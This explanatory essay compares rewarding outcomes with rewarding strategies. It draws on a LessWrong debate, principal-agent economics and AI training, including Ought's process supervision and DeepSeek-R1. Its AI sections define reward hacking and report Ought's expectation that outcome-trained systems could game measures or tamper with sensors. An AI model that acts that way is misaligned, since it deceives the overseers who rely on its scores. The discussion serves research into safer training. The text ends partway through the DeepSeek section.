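# Rewarding outcomes or rewarding strategies: why incentives weaken and misfire as the measure drifts from the goal

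## What a reward can be attached to

People use rewards and punishments to influence what others do. Employers use wages, teachers use marks, and the readers of a web forum use votes. Engineers who train AI systems use a number that a program or a person assigns to the system's output. All of them have to tie the reward to something they can observe, which can be the result of an action or the way it was carried out. Economists study this choice as part of the principal–agent problem, which is how to get one party to act in the interest of another who cannot see everything the first one does. Machine learning engineers face the same choice whenever they decide what to score. Problems arise in both fields because what people can observe is seldom exactly what they want.

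In the summer of 2019, a commenter on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, described two members of a tribe. One hunts rabbits for a week and the other sits around the campfire. Both end the week with no rabbits, which raises the question of whether the tribe should treat them alike. The commenter thought that having tried ought to mean something, but granted that a person who hunts for a single day and brings home one rabbit has done better than either of them. The commenter also wondered whether the week of hunting had at least produced some "expected rabbit".

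Suppose a day's hunting has a one in five chance of yielding one rabbit, and otherwise yields nothing. A week of hunting then yields 1.4 rabbits on average, and that average is the expected rabbit. But the chance of seven bad days in a row is 0.8⁷, or about 21%, so someone who hunts every day still catches nothing in roughly one week in five, while an idler catches nothing in any week.

The example also assumes that the tribe knows who hunted, which a real tribe might not. Suppose the tribe sees only the bags, and initially thinks each member is as likely to have hunted as to have idled. An empty bag should then raise its confidence that the owner idled to about 83% (1 divided by 1.21). That is decent evidence, but if the tribe punishes everyone who comes home with nothing, about one in six of the people it punishes will have hunted all week.

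### From the choice to the reward

Between what the hunter decides and what she gets to eat there is a chain of causes:

choice of strategy → execution → luck → result → measured result → reward

The hunter chooses whether to hunt, and in which valley. She sets her snares well or badly. The weather and the foxes also affect the catch, but as outside influences rather than steps anyone takes. The result is the number of rabbits she catches. The measured result is the number somebody counts back at camp, which can differ if, for instance, she ate one on the way home. The reward is an extra share of the food.

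An *outcome reward* depends on the result of an action. Economists call it output-based pay, and machine-learning researchers call it outcome supervision. A *strategy reward* depends on how the agent acted, regardless of the result. The corresponding terms are input-based pay and process supervision. In both cases the reward goes to a person, so "rewarding results" is shorthand for rewarding someone for a result. For example, a hunter gets food on the condition that she catches a rabbit.

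The two labels suggest two separate kinds of reward, but the tribe could attach the extra food at any of a number of points.

| What earns the extra food | What comes between the hunter's choice and it | What the tribe has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a good valley | Nothing | The hunter's plan, and which valleys are good |
| Hours in the woods | Whether she keeps to the plan | When she leaves and when she returns |
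| Well-set snares | Her skill as well | Every snare |
| Rabbits counted at camp | Weather, foxes and the count as well | The bag |
| Nobody hungry at the end of winter | The other hunters, the stores and the season as well | Everyone's health, months later |

The *causal distance* is the number of steps and outside influences between the agent's choice and the thing rewarded, and it grows from the top row to the bottom. Strategy rewards and outcome rewards therefore differ only in degree. A rabbit is an outcome to someone looking at snares, but one step in a strategy to someone worried about getting through the winter. Many real arrangements use more than one point at once. An ordinary job pays a monthly wage for turning up and doing the work, and ends in dismissal if the work keeps failing to produce results.

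### Measures that miss the target

The *principal* is the party that sets the reward, here the tribe. The *agent* is the person or system whose behaviour the reward should influence, here the hunter. The *target* is what the principal wants, here enough food for everyone, whether or not it comes from rabbits. A *proxy*, or measure, is the observable quantity the principal bases the reward on, such as the number of rabbits in the bag or hours in the woods.

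Principals use proxies mostly because judging the target itself takes too much effort. One example in the LessWrong discussion was "proof of work", which engineers devised to fight spam. The sender's computer has to carry out a small calculation for each message, which is negligible for an ordinary correspondent but adds up to a great deal of computation for a spammer with a million addresses. The calculation has no bearing on whether a particular message is worth reading, but checking it takes far less effort than reading the message. One commenter had complained that asking critics to show effort was the same kind of scheme, a tax on criticism. Another replied that the tax might be worth having, as with spam, because working out whether a criticism makes sense takes a reader's time.

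Proxies go wrong in two quite different ways. *Noise* is variation in the measure that the agent does not control. Frost keeps the rabbits underground, a fox empties a snare, the person at camp loses count. Noise shrinks with repetition. On the odds above, a hunter comes home empty four weeks running with a probability of 0.8²⁸, about one in five hundred, so a tribe that waits a month before it judges will hardly ever mistake a hunter for an idler. (It also leaves its hunters a month without any reward, which is a cost of its own.)

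*Distortion* is the degree to which actions that raise the measure differ from actions that serve the target. If the tribe counts rabbits when it needs food, a hunter does better by walking past a deer and by bringing home five scrawny young rabbits instead of two fat ones. Counting carefully for a year doesn't reduce the distortion, because it only makes the rabbit count more precise.

Noise and distortion can occur separately. A tribe that counts a hunter's hours in the woods gets a measure with almost no noise, because she controls those hours almost completely. But the distortion is large, because an hour asleep counts as much as an hour of tracking.

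The word "distance" is therefore ambiguous in this debate. It can mean causal distance, which runs from the agent's choice to the measure, or distortion, which is the gap between the measure and the target. Counting rabbits instead of hours in the woods moves the measure further from the hunter's choice but closer to the food. Anyone who claims that a proxy has moved further away needs to say what it has moved away from, because the case for each kind of reward depends a good deal on the answer.

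Distortion can also grow over time, which is called *drift*. One cause is that circumstances change. By late winter the rabbits are thin, so the same count feeds fewer people. The other cause is that agents find new ways to raise the measure. Eventually a hunter notices that a litter dug out of a burrow counts as much as the same number of grown rabbits, and the count then rises without any increase in meat.

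These faults affect a reward in two ways. *Dilution* weakens its influence on the choice that the principal meant to influence. Suppose the tribe hands out extra meat only when thirty hunters together have had a good month. One hunter's decision to get up before dawn then barely changes her own share, so she has little reason to do it. *Misdirection* strengthens behaviour that the principal did not mean to reward. If the tribe rewards hours spent in the woods, hunters take long naps there. If it rewards rabbits caught, a hunter who wore a lucky charm on the day of a big catch may start spending her mornings making charms. A diluted reward is mostly wasted, but a misdirected one produces behaviour that the tribe might have been better off without.

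### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement about proxies is *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure tends to lose its link to the target once somebody uses it to steer behaviour. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when the authorities use them for control. The popular version, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, is a later rewording. In that version, "target" means the number people have to hit, not the thing the principal wants.

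Before the tribe rewards hunters for rabbits, the rabbit count is a fair guide to how well they are feeding people, because a hunter who is out all day and knows the country tends to bring back rabbits along with roots, fish and the occasional deer. Once the tribe starts rewarding rabbits, the hunters stop bringing back roots and fish. The rabbit count rises, but the total amount of food may well fall, even though nobody has cheated or miscounted. The count was a good guide to the food supply only while people hunted the way they used to, and the reward changed how they hunt.

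Goodhart's law applies to a measure anywhere on the causal chain, to hours as much as to rabbits, so it isn't enough on its own to determine where to attach the reward. In the LessWrong discussion, for example, one commenter invoked the law against rewarding results, and another replied that this was backwards, because a principal who rewards approved strategies will fail to reward anyone who comes up with a better one.

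### Rewards in the training of AI systems

*Reinforcement learning* trains an AI system by trial and reward. The system produces an action, such as a move in a game or a written answer, and a program or a human grader gives it a numerical score, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the system's internal settings to make high-scoring actions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats many times. For a mathematics problem, the engineers might give one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise, which is an outcome reward, or they might score each line of the working, which is a strategy reward. If only the final answer is scored, a simple version of the algorithm makes every line of a successful solution more likely, including a wrong line that happened to do no harm. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which earlier choice deserves the credit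 or blame for a later result. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward in a way that does not serve the target.

The hunter knows about the extra meat, wants it, and can guess what the tribe hoped to achieve by offering it, but an AI system in training need not want its reward or know that it exists. The training algorithm changes the system in whatever way tends to raise its scores, so the engineers' intentions affect the system only through those scores.

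### The complaint that started the discussion

The discussion began on 31 July 2019, when Sebastian Marshall, who writes on LessWrong as lionhearted, published *Drive-By Low-Effort Criticism*, a two-minute read that drew 61 comments. His example was a long proposal about the rationalist community by another member, Raemon. It ran to 5,444 words, linked to 26 other posts and included a Venn diagram, and Marshall guessed that it had taken more than ten hours to write. The two replies at the top of the page were quick and negative, and the writer of one had not read the whole piece. Marshall argued that authors who get this sort of reception will write fewer such posts, whether or not the criticism is correct.

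In the terms used for the hunt, the forum's readers are the principal, the author is the agent, and votes and comments are the rewards and punishments. The target is something like true and useful writing, and the complaint amounts to a request that readers give some weight to the effort behind a post. Another commenter said more bluntly that even a helpful correction works as a punishment, so the forum gets a few mistakes fixed and then the author stops writing.

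Raemon did not accept the example. He had asked one of the two critics to copy her comment over from Facebook, where she had been answering a shorter version of the post. The other critic was his roommate, with whom he had argued the matter at length. He thought both were engaging seriously, so the supposed punishment had not worked on him. Another commenter pointed out that it could still put off other people, because a newcomer who sees a curt reply can't tell that the two people are roommates. A principal who publicly rewards or punishes one agent also influences everyone who watches, and they may interpret the signal differently.

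The sharpest objection to the complaint was that only results matter and effort has no merit of its own. On this view, a long, carefully referenced post that is wrong should lose votes, and the one-line comment that refutes it should gain them. The example of the two tribe members with empty bags came up in the argument over this claim. Hunting is a rather easy case for the claim, because anyone can count rabbits at the end of the week, while the worth of a forum post, a scientific paper or a new company may be hard to judge even years later. The commenter who defended rewarding people for the rabbits they catch conceded this and did not promise that the reasoning would apply to things very unlike rabbits.

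One position is to reward the strategy, because a reward close to the agent's choice is less likely to weaken, or to reinforce something else, before it reaches that choice. A second is to reward the result and let the hunters work out for themselves how many rabbits to expect. A third is to set the *incentive strength*, meaning how much reward one more unit of the measure earns, according to how well the measure tracks the target. A tribe would then give a large reward per rabbit where rabbits are most of what it eats, and little or nothing where they are not.

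## The case for rewarding the strategy

An author can decide to spend ten hours on a post but can't simply decide to make it correct. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion began the defence of strategy rewards from this point. If readers punish posts that turn out badly, the commenter argued, they end up discouraging effort in general, because effort is what the author chooses. Careful posts are more likely to be good than careless ones, all else being equal, so the forum would get fewer good posts.

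When another participant said that people should reward results and never strategies or attempts, the same commenter replied that this was far from obvious and gave a general argument for the opposite view.

### The argument from causal distance

The commenter bases a conclusion about what to reward on the number of causal links between an agent and a reward. They gave reasons for some steps of the argument but only asserted others.

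| Step | Support for it |
|---|---|
| A result lies more causal links away from the agent than a strategy does. | Follows from what the words mean |
| More links mean more things that could have led to the reward. | Argued: the effect of the reward has to pass back through every link |
| The reward's influence divides among all those things, so each gets less (dilution). | Asserted: no reason why influence should divide like a fixed sum |
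| The agent cannot tell which of them the principal meant, so the reward may strengthen the wrong one (misdirection). | Asserted, without an example |
| Misdirection becomes much more likely as the distance grows. | Asserted, without a rate or a case |
| Strategies are therefore the better thing to reward, leaving aside the effort of judging them. | Argued from the steps above |

Suppose a hunter brings home four rabbits and the tribe rewards her with ten extra portions of meat. That day she got up before dawn, went to the north valley, used new snares, moved them at noon and wore a lucky charm. If she has no idea which of the five helped and credits them equally, each gets two portions' worth of encouragement. If the tribe had given her the ten portions for getting up before dawn, all ten would have encouraged early rising. If the tribe instead waits until the end of winter and rewards her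 because nobody went hungry, she has to spread the credit over a hundred mornings, and each gets hardly any.

The charm belongs on the list because the commenter spoke of *potential* causes. Credit spreads over everything that, as far as the hunter can tell, might have led to the rabbits, including things that had no effect. The same process therefore both dilutes and misdirects the credit, since the two portions that go to the charm don't go to early rising.

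The equal split is the argument's weak point, because a hunter who wore the charm last week and caught nothing has some reason to doubt it. Over a season she can learn a good deal about what works, and the tribe can also tell her what it is rewarding. So the argument looks strongest for an agent that can learn only from the reward, such as an animal or an AI system in training, and weaker for people who can ask.

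The commenter also called the conclusion a form of Goodhart's law, which doesn't quite fit. Goodhart's law is about distortion, while this argument is about causal distance, and a measure such as hours in the woods can have a lot of one and little of the other. Evidence for the law therefore doesn't necessarily show that rewards weaken with causal distance.

### Punishing people for bad luck

Other participants defended strategy rewards on grounds that don't depend on how credit divides. One was worried about what happens to risky methods. A tribe needs some hunters who reliably bring back a little, because a week in which everybody fails could kill everyone. But it may also have a use for an expedition to a distant valley that usually fails and occasionally feeds the whole camp. If the tribe punishes every failed expedition, hunters will stop going, and over a year it may eat fewer rabbits.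 (Whether they really stop depends on how large the rewards for success are and how much the hunters mind risk.)

Another participant described a friend who takes a gamble on behalf of a shared club. Everyone knows the odds are good, but the friend loses. The participant thought it would be better to reward the friend anyway, since the club would want the same decision next time. Rewarding results also means rewarding people who chose badly but got lucky. The less predictable the environment, the more rewards depend on luck.

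*Process Orientation*, a post with examples from programmers' work, describes how a manager could put this into practice. The manager reviews as many of a person's decisions as possible, such as whether to rewrite a component now or whether some code has been tested enough to release. For each one, the manager ignores how it turned out and asks whether it was the right decision at the time, given the person's knowledge and abilities. People are expected to make the right decision usually, but not always.

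The participant with the gambling friend also pointed to common practice, such as monthly wages and contractors who bill by the hour. The participant said plumbers get paid for coming, whether or not they fix the toilet. An opponent who had hired many tradespeople said one pays only for a working toilet. Both relied mostly on personal experience. Even if most of the economy pays for time, this could be because results are hard to specify in a contract or because workers want a steady income, rather than because paying for time gets better work.

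### Rare successes and Skinner's pigeons

If a principal rewards only final success, a beginner may never receive a reward. Machine-learning researchers call this a *sparse reward*. Suppose a task has five steps, and a beginner gets each right by luck one time in ten. The chance of getting all five right in one attempt is one in 100,000, so the beginner will almost certainly give up before earning a reward, having learned nothing about the steps. If the principal instead rewards each step separately, and the beginner remembers a step after a single reward, each step takes about ten tries and the whole task takes about fifty.

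A sparse reward hardly ever arrives, which is a different problem from dilution, where the reward arrives but is spread too thinly. Sparsity depends on how rare success is, not on how many causal links lead to it, so it isn't a problem where beginners succeed fairly often, as they do with rabbits.

Animal trainers deal with sparse rewards by *shaping*, which means rewarding closer and closer approximations to the behaviour they want. One commenter quoted the American psychologist B. F. Skinner on how to get a pigeon to peck at a spot on the wall of its cage. The trainer first feeds the bird whenever it turns slightly towards the spot. Once it does this often, the trainer holds back the food until the bird also moves a little towards the spot, and then until it comes closer still. Next the bird has to move its head forward, and finally it has to touch the spot with its beak. Skinner noted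 that the chance of a bird doing the whole thing unprompted is very low and may be zero, so a trainer who waited for the first peck might never get the chance to reward it.

The commenter thought this was even more true of people, because writing something new, true and clear is much harder than pecking a spot. Adults don't withhold praise from a five-year-old until she writes fluent prose, and a child punished for each spelling mistake would probably stop trying to write. On this view, a forum that wants excellent posts has to encourage the mediocre ones that come before them.

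Shaping is good evidence that rewarding intermediate steps can produce behaviour that rewarding only the finished product would never reach. It is weaker evidence for rewarding effort as such. Skinner's trainer stops rewarding each approximation once the bird has mastered it. If a slight turn of the head kept earning food, the bird would have no reason to do more. The trainer also knows what the finished behaviour looks like and can see whether each movement brings the bird closer to it. A spelling teacher is in much the same position, but a reader hoping for an original idea doesn't know what it will look like and so can't judge whether each step leads towards it.

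### Results that arrive too late

Several participants doubted that principals who claim to reward results actually do. The value of a scientific discovery may take decades to become clear, so universities reward publications instead. Publications look like results, but for this purpose they are only another proxy. One commenter had the impression, from anecdotes, that pressure to publish had made science worse without producing more of it.

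The same commenter mentioned start-up companies, which can take many years to make money. Few founders could go that long without an income, and many wouldn't want to risk their own savings. Investors therefore pay for the attempt in stages as the company develops, and they expect many of the companies to fail. Rewarding companies only after they succeeded would tie the reward to real results, but might lead to fewer successful companies. The example mixes rewards for strategy and outcomes, though, since a company has to show some progress to get its next round of money, and the investors make money only if some of the companies succeed.

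The most developed version of this point concerns AI. In April 2022 Ought, a nonprofit that worked on using machine learning to support reasoning, published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun. The essay places AI systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. People build process-based systems by breaking a task into steps that a human can understand and supervising each step directly. In outcome-based systems, training adjusts the whole system at once to improve the final result.

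Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives two main reasons for rewarding the strategy. The first is that for many important tasks, nobody can collect the results in time. Engineers training a system to predict a policy's effects over thirty years can't wait thirty years for each score, but they can get scores within minutes for keeping people watching videos or persuading someone in a short conversation. Ought expected that if engineers could train only on results, AI would improve fastest at tasks that can be scored quickly and fall behind in forecasting, government and AI safety research, where help would be worth more.

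The proposed remedy is to break a long task into short ones that a person can judge separately. One of Ought's examples is finding out whether iron supplements would help someone. The system first makes the question precise and searches for studies. It then checks whether each study looked at similar people, whether it was a randomised trial or a combined analysis of such trials, and whether it has serious flaws. It discards the studies that fail and summarises the rest, and if none are left it loosens the question and starts again. People can demonstrate each step or grade the system's attempts at it without waiting to see whether the supplements worked.

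Ought's second reason is that a capable system will learn to game any measure of results. Engineers can't write down everything they care about, so they train on a proxy that doesn't fully separate good results from results that only seem good. Ought expected that a system trained this way would eventually tamper with sensors or corrupt an institution if that became an easier way to raise its score than doing the job. People may be able to avoid this if they understand what each component is for and have good arguments that it does that and nothing else. In a heading, Ought described this as safety "by construction", but its argument is more cautious and depends on engineers being able to divide the work into parts that people understand.

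Both reasons are stronger than the one from causal distance, at least for AI, because they don't assume anything about how a reward divides among its causes. The first relies only on the fact that some results come too late to train on, which is hard to dispute. The second, about distortion, has an obvious weakness, because a human grader's opinion of a step is also a proxy.

The idea is older than the essay. *Thoughts on process based supervision* traces it to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, by way of Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about it after Ought did. According to a January 2025 update to that post, people now also call the idea MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The system learns to take steps that its supervisor approves of at the time, and the supervisor thinks about the long run.

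Ought acknowledged that its approach faced an obstacle, because engineers can almost always do better on any single measure of performance by training the whole system on it. The components then stop meaning what their designers intended. MuZero, a program that learned to play chess, Go and shogi at expert level, has a component that looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But all its components were trained together to win games, so this one needn't correspond to anything a human player would recognise. Ought also pointed out that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole had already replaced more structured ones and performed much better.

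For these reasons Ought expected most practical systems to combine process-based and outcome-based approaches. For example, a business adviser could imitate decisions that look sensible to a human supervisor beforehand, and use predictions of long-term results only to choose among options that look about equally good. Ought thought the world would probably be doing well if most systems were largely process-based, with a little training on outcomes, by the time AI transforms the economy.

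### What it costs to judge a strategy

The commenter who argued from causal distance admitted that results have one large advantage, because it takes very little thought to see whether a result is good and a great deal to work out whether a strategy is worth following on average. The commenter thought this was why large companies, where attention is often scarce, reward staff on numbers that are easy to measure, and why they so often run into Goodhart's law. To judge strategy, the manager in *Process Orientation* has to reconstruct what an employee knew at the moment of each decision, for dozens of decisions, whereas counting finished projects would take an afternoon.

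Someone on the same side thought this conceded too much, because with forum posts the result can be harder to judge than the strategy. It might take a lot of evidence to establish that people who put in more effort and try more ideas eventually produce more good ones. But a reader who believes this can easily apply it by encouraging people who make a serious and plausible attempt to add to the forum's knowledge. A post that turns out to be wrong can still deserve encouragement if many people would have made the same mistake, because everyone then learns from the correction.

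Under this reply, the principal still has to find out which strategies work, but doing so once reduces the work in every later case. That is worthwhile as long as the principal got it right. Suppose the friend who gambled for the club thought there was a 90% chance of winning, and the other members thought it was 10%. A participant asked whether the club should then reward the good intention or punish the mistaken belief. Members who judge the decision have to rely on their own estimate of the odds, which may be worse than the friend's.

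Beliefs about which strategies work usually come from results. The tribe knows that setting snares before dawn is a good idea because hunters who did it came back with rabbits. Ought's answer was that people can sometimes trust a plan by reasoning about its parts. One of its examples was the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and the plan for unfolding them in space. But those engineers had spent years testing the parts on the ground, and people can test much less of a thirty-year policy forecast in advance.

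## The case for rewarding the result

In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter replied to the rabbit example that the tribe wants rabbits, so it should reward rabbits, and hunters will then think about the expected number themselves. Rewarding expected rabbits mixes up two levels. Estimating the odds is part of hunting, and a tribe that rewards hunters according to its own estimate takes that part away from them.

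Rewarding the result gives one answer to the question about the friend who gambled for a club and disagreed with the other members about the odds. Suppose the bet wins $10 or loses $5, and the club passes the whole gain or loss on to the friend. If the chance of winning is really 90%, the friend gains $8.50 on average by betting. If it is 10%, the friend loses $3.50 on average. Either way, the friend has a reason to get the odds right, and the club doesn't need an opinion about them.

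The commenter gave much the same answer to the worry about expeditions to distant valleys. As long as rewards and punishments are in proportion to results, a hunter who is right about a risky method gains more than she loses over time. This assumes she doesn't mind risk, but the commenter added that a hunter who does wouldn't have tried the method anyway. An opponent replied that nearly everyone minds risk, even the founders of start-ups, because a tenth million dollars is worth less to them than any of the first nine. So people will turn down some bets that the club or tribe would like them to take, unless it pays them extra for the swings in their income.

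Rewarding results also lets people adopt better methods. Suppose the tribe pays for snares set before dawn because they have worked in the past, and one hunter discovers that nets at dusk catch twice as many rabbits. She must either give up her pay to use the nets or first persuade everyone else that they work. If the tribe pays for rabbits instead, she can switch the same evening. A strategy reward can be no better than the principal's list of good strategies, which tends to be out of date.

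The same commenter rejected the argument from causal distance because it assumes that the principal has a particular behaviour in mind and tries to encourage it by rewarding its results. The commenter agreed that this would be unwise, but said the tribe shouldn't have a particular behaviour in mind at all. If early rising, new snares and the north valley all helped, the tribe has no reason to care how the hunter divides the credit among them.

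That deals with only part of the problem, because the lucky charm may still get a share. The commenter evidently expected people to see through charms, and said that a rationality forum that ran on Skinner's methods would already have admitted defeat.

The forum had another reason to be wary of rewarding effort: people can display effort without producing anything good. The commenter quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that programmers should think of lines of code as lines spent, not lines produced, and applied the same idea to words. The philosopher Edmund Gettier is famous for a three-page paper that upset the usual definition of knowledge, and a forum that rewarded visible work would presumably have given more credit to a longer paper. Another participant thought that readers are less likely to notice muddled thinking in a post that looks like hard work. If so, rewarding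 apparent effort makes some of the mistakes that most need correcting harder to notice.

### Results that were never results

The defenders of outcome rewards responded to the example of scientific publishing by arguing that a publication was never the result anyone wanted. One of them asked the forum to reserve the phrase "rewarding results" for cases where people actually reward results, and to call it self-deception when people reward something else and mistake it for the result.

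If a tribe pays for rabbit tails and hunters start cutting the tails off live rabbits, the tribe has learned that tails are a bad measure of meat, but not that paying for meat would fail. Many of the best-known stories about bad incentives are also about bad measures, and a bad measure of effort would fail in the same way.

But if every failure of an outcome reward shows that the principal picked the wrong outcome, the advice to reward results helps only those who can observe the right one. A university that can't see the value of a discovery for thirty years still has to decide whom to promote this spring without guidance from that advice.

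### What the hunter knows and the tribe does not

Economists have made the argument about hunters and odds more precise with the term *specific knowledge*, from Michael Jensen and William Meckling. It refers to what an agent knows about which actions work but cannot easily tell the principal. A hunter who has just seen fresh tracks has specific knowledge, but it may be worthless by the time she walks back to camp to report them.

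Raith (2008), in *Specific knowledge and performance measurement*, modelled an agent who knows more than the principal about what each action will be worth. The principal can base pay on input measures, which are related to the agent's actions, and on an output measure, which is related to the principal's payoff. Input-based pay keeps the agent's income as steady as possible, but only output-based pay encourages the agent to use that knowledge efficiently. Raith found that using both is generally best.

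A small example shows what input pay wastes. A hunter who puts effort *a* into a day gets food worth θ*a*, where θ (theta) is how good the valley is that day. The work tires her by *a*²/2, so each extra unit of effort is harder than the one before. The surplus is the value of the food minus the tiredness. θ is 1.5 on half of all days and 0.5 on the rest. The hunter can tell from the tracks which kind of day it is, but the tribe knows only the odds.

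Suppose the tribe can measure her effort perfectly and orders her to set *a* = 1 every day. That is the best single order, since θ is 1 on average. The surplus is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 on good days and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on bad days, so the average surplus is 0.5.

Now suppose the tribe lets her keep all the food she catches in return for a fixed daily fee. She does best by working until the burden of a little more effort equals the extra food it brings in, so she sets *a* = θ. On good days the surplus is 2.25 − 1.125 = 1.125, and on bad days it is 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125. The average is 0.625, which is 25% more than under orders.

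Her average effort is 1 in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from working harder on the days when work is more productive. No measure of effort, however accurate, could have produced it, because the tribe lacked information about the valley, not about her effort. The tribe could ask her, but if it paid more per hour on good days and she cared only about her pay, she would report that every day was good.

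Suppose now that luck, such as foxes and frost, also affects the catch after the hunter has chosen her effort, and that she dislikes an uneven income. The tribe pays her *b* for each unit of food and 1 − *b* for each unit of effort, where *b* is the incentive strength of the output reward. She then chooses *a* = 1 + *b*(θ − 1), so a larger *b* makes her respond more to the tracks. In the usual textbook model, the burden of risk is *rσ*²*b*²/2, where *r* is her dislike of risk and *σ*² is the variance of the luck. With *rσ*² = 0.25, three ways of paying her compare as follows.

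| Pay | Effort on good and bad days | Surplus before risk | Burden of risk | Surplus after risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort only (*b* = 0) | 1 and 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Half and half (*b* = 0.5) | 1.25 and 0.75 | 0.594 | 0.031 | 0.563 |
| Food only (*b* = 1) | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.500 |

The mixture beats both pure schemes, even though the tribe measures effort without any error. The first small amount of output pay always helps in this example. The benefit of using her knowledge rises in proportion to *b* at first, while the burden of risk rises with *b*² and so starts from almost nothing. The best value is *b* = *v*/(*v* + *rσ*²), where *v* is the variance of θ, here 0.25. More luck lowers it, but only complete certainty about the valley brings it to zero. (The table leaves out the swings in income that come from good and bad days in the valley. Including them would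 lower the best *b*, again without bringing it to zero.)

### Why uncertain work often pays by results

In the formula, uncertainty about luck is a reason to pay less for output, but uncertainty about what the agent should be doing is a reason to pay more.

For a long time, economists studying how strong incentives should be mostly considered luck. In the standard model the best incentive strength is 1/(1 + *rσ*²) when effort costs *a*²/2, so the more luck affects output, the weaker the reward for output should be. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, compared this prediction with the published evidence and found little support for it. Among eleven studies of pay, mostly of company executives, three found weaker incentives where risk was higher, three found stronger ones and five found no clear relation. All three studies of sharecroppers, who farm someone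 else's land for a share of the crop, found that farmers kept a larger share where returns were riskier. Three of five studies of franchising found that firms in riskier settings were more likely to use franchisees, who live largely off their outlets' profits, instead of salaried managers. The other two found no relation.

Prendergast explained this with the example of a construction company that manages projects in Canada and Armenia. Headquarters knows how to do business in Canada, so it makes most of the decisions, checks that the local manager carries them out, and pays a salary with a small bonus. It knows much less about Armenia. It could check that the manager there was busy, but it wouldn't know whether they were doing the right things. So it leaves the decisions to the manager and ties their pay to the project's profit.

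His model is similar. An agent can work on one of several tasks and knows how much each would produce, while the principal knows only the odds. The agent also slightly prefers one task for private reasons, and the principal doesn't know which. Measuring output costs more than measuring effort. If the principal pays for effort, an agent who is free to choose picks the preferred task, and a task the principal assigns may well not be the most productive. If the principal pays for output, the agent picks the most productive task.

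When two tasks look the same to the principal and their values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the better one is worth about 0.56σ more on average than an assigned task. Paying for output is worthwhile when this gain exceeds the extra cost of measuring output plus half the value of the agent's private pleasure, which the agent now often has to give up. This is more likely when uncertainty is greater. With three tasks the gain rises to about 0.85σ, so the model also predicts more pay for output in complicated jobs. Prendergast left risk aversion out of the model to isolate this effect and didn't claim that uncertainty always strengthens incentives.

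Even if the principal can ask the agent for advice, paying for output is still better once uncertainty is high enough. In one version with three tasks, the agent proposes two, the most productive one and the agent's own favourite, and the principal picks between them at random, which captures only half of the gain from choosing the best task. When uncertainty is moderate, the principal may do best to rule out the least promising tasks, let the agent choose among the rest, and pay for effort.

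Sometimes the agent doesn't know what to do in advance either. In a new company, the right work can change within days, so a contract that lists approved activities would need constant rewriting, while one that pays for profit can stay the same. The commenter made a similar point about better methods of hunting, but here the old method goes out of date even if nobody invents a new one.

The evidence for the explanation is indirect. In eight studies that Prendergast cited, firms were more likely to use franchisees where outlets were hard to supervise, such as those far from headquarters or in thinly populated areas. That fits the idea that principals pay for results when they can't direct the work. But researchers rarely observe how much freedom a worker has, which is the part of the argument that most needs testing. Corgnet and Hernán-González's *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and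 Incentives* did find the standard trade-off in a laboratory workplace. When the relation between effort and output was made noisier, participants acting as principals raised fixed pay and cut performance pay. This needn't contradict Prendergast, because his argument concerns uncertainty about which task to do, while the experiment added noise to the measure, which is the case the standard model describes.

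Uncertainty gives a principal more reason to pay for output, but it can also make the measure of output easier to manipulate. Using a model of distorted measures from the economist George Baker, Prendergast showed that his result can then reverse, with output pay becoming worse as uncertainty rises. The manager in Armenia might be able to falsify the accounts because nobody at headquarters understands the local bookkeeping. If a hospital rewards surgeons for low death rates, a surgeon can avoid risky patients. Colleagues would probably notice this with routine appendix operations, but they might not with experimental surgery, where there is less agreement about who should have the operation.

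### Training an AI system on right answers

Mathematics problems with known answers suit outcome rewards because a program can check the result instantly. In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported what it had achieved by training mainly on such checks. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with a large language model that had learned to predict text from web pages and e-books. They trained one version, R1-Zero, without first showing it worked solutions to imitate.

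The reward for R1-Zero had two parts of equal weight. The first was for a correct result, which a program checked by comparing the final answer with the known one in mathematics, and by running the code on a set of tests in programming. The second was for layout. The model had to put its working between two markers and its answer after them, but the working could contain anything.

For each question, the model produced sixteen attempts. The training algorithm scored each attempt by taking its reward, subtracting the average of the sixteen rewards and dividing by their standard deviation. If all sixteen have the right layout and four have the right answer, each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all sixteen are wrong instead, they all score the same, and the model learns nothing from the question.

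That last case is the problem of sparse rewards again, so it matters that the model could already solve some problems before this training. It initially scored 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. At that success rate, sixteen attempts at a question would include at least one correct answer about 93% of the time. At a success rate of one in a thousand, that would happen less than 2% of the time.

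Over 10,400 rounds of training, R1-Zero's score on the competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score. Its answers also became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work, went back over mistakes and tried other approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in these passages. Checking was not rewarded directly, but attempts that included it presumably reached the right answer more often, so training made it more common.

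It is less clear how much of this was new. Guo and colleagues wrote that the original model's web training data contained a great deal of mathematical reasoning, including some answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that further training could pick out the better solutions from those the model could already produce. To check this, they applied a similar method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a smaller model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model and so not trained on its output. It scored 22.3% on the same competition, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version. But two small models they had tried early on did not improve, and they concluded that the method depends heavily on the starting model's capability.

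### Why DeepSeek did not reward the steps

DeepSeek's researchers had two sets of reasons for not directing how the model reasoned. First, they suspected that training it on human examples would limit it to human methods, and they noted that written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that went into them. The argument about the tribe's nets and snares applies here to human mathematicians.

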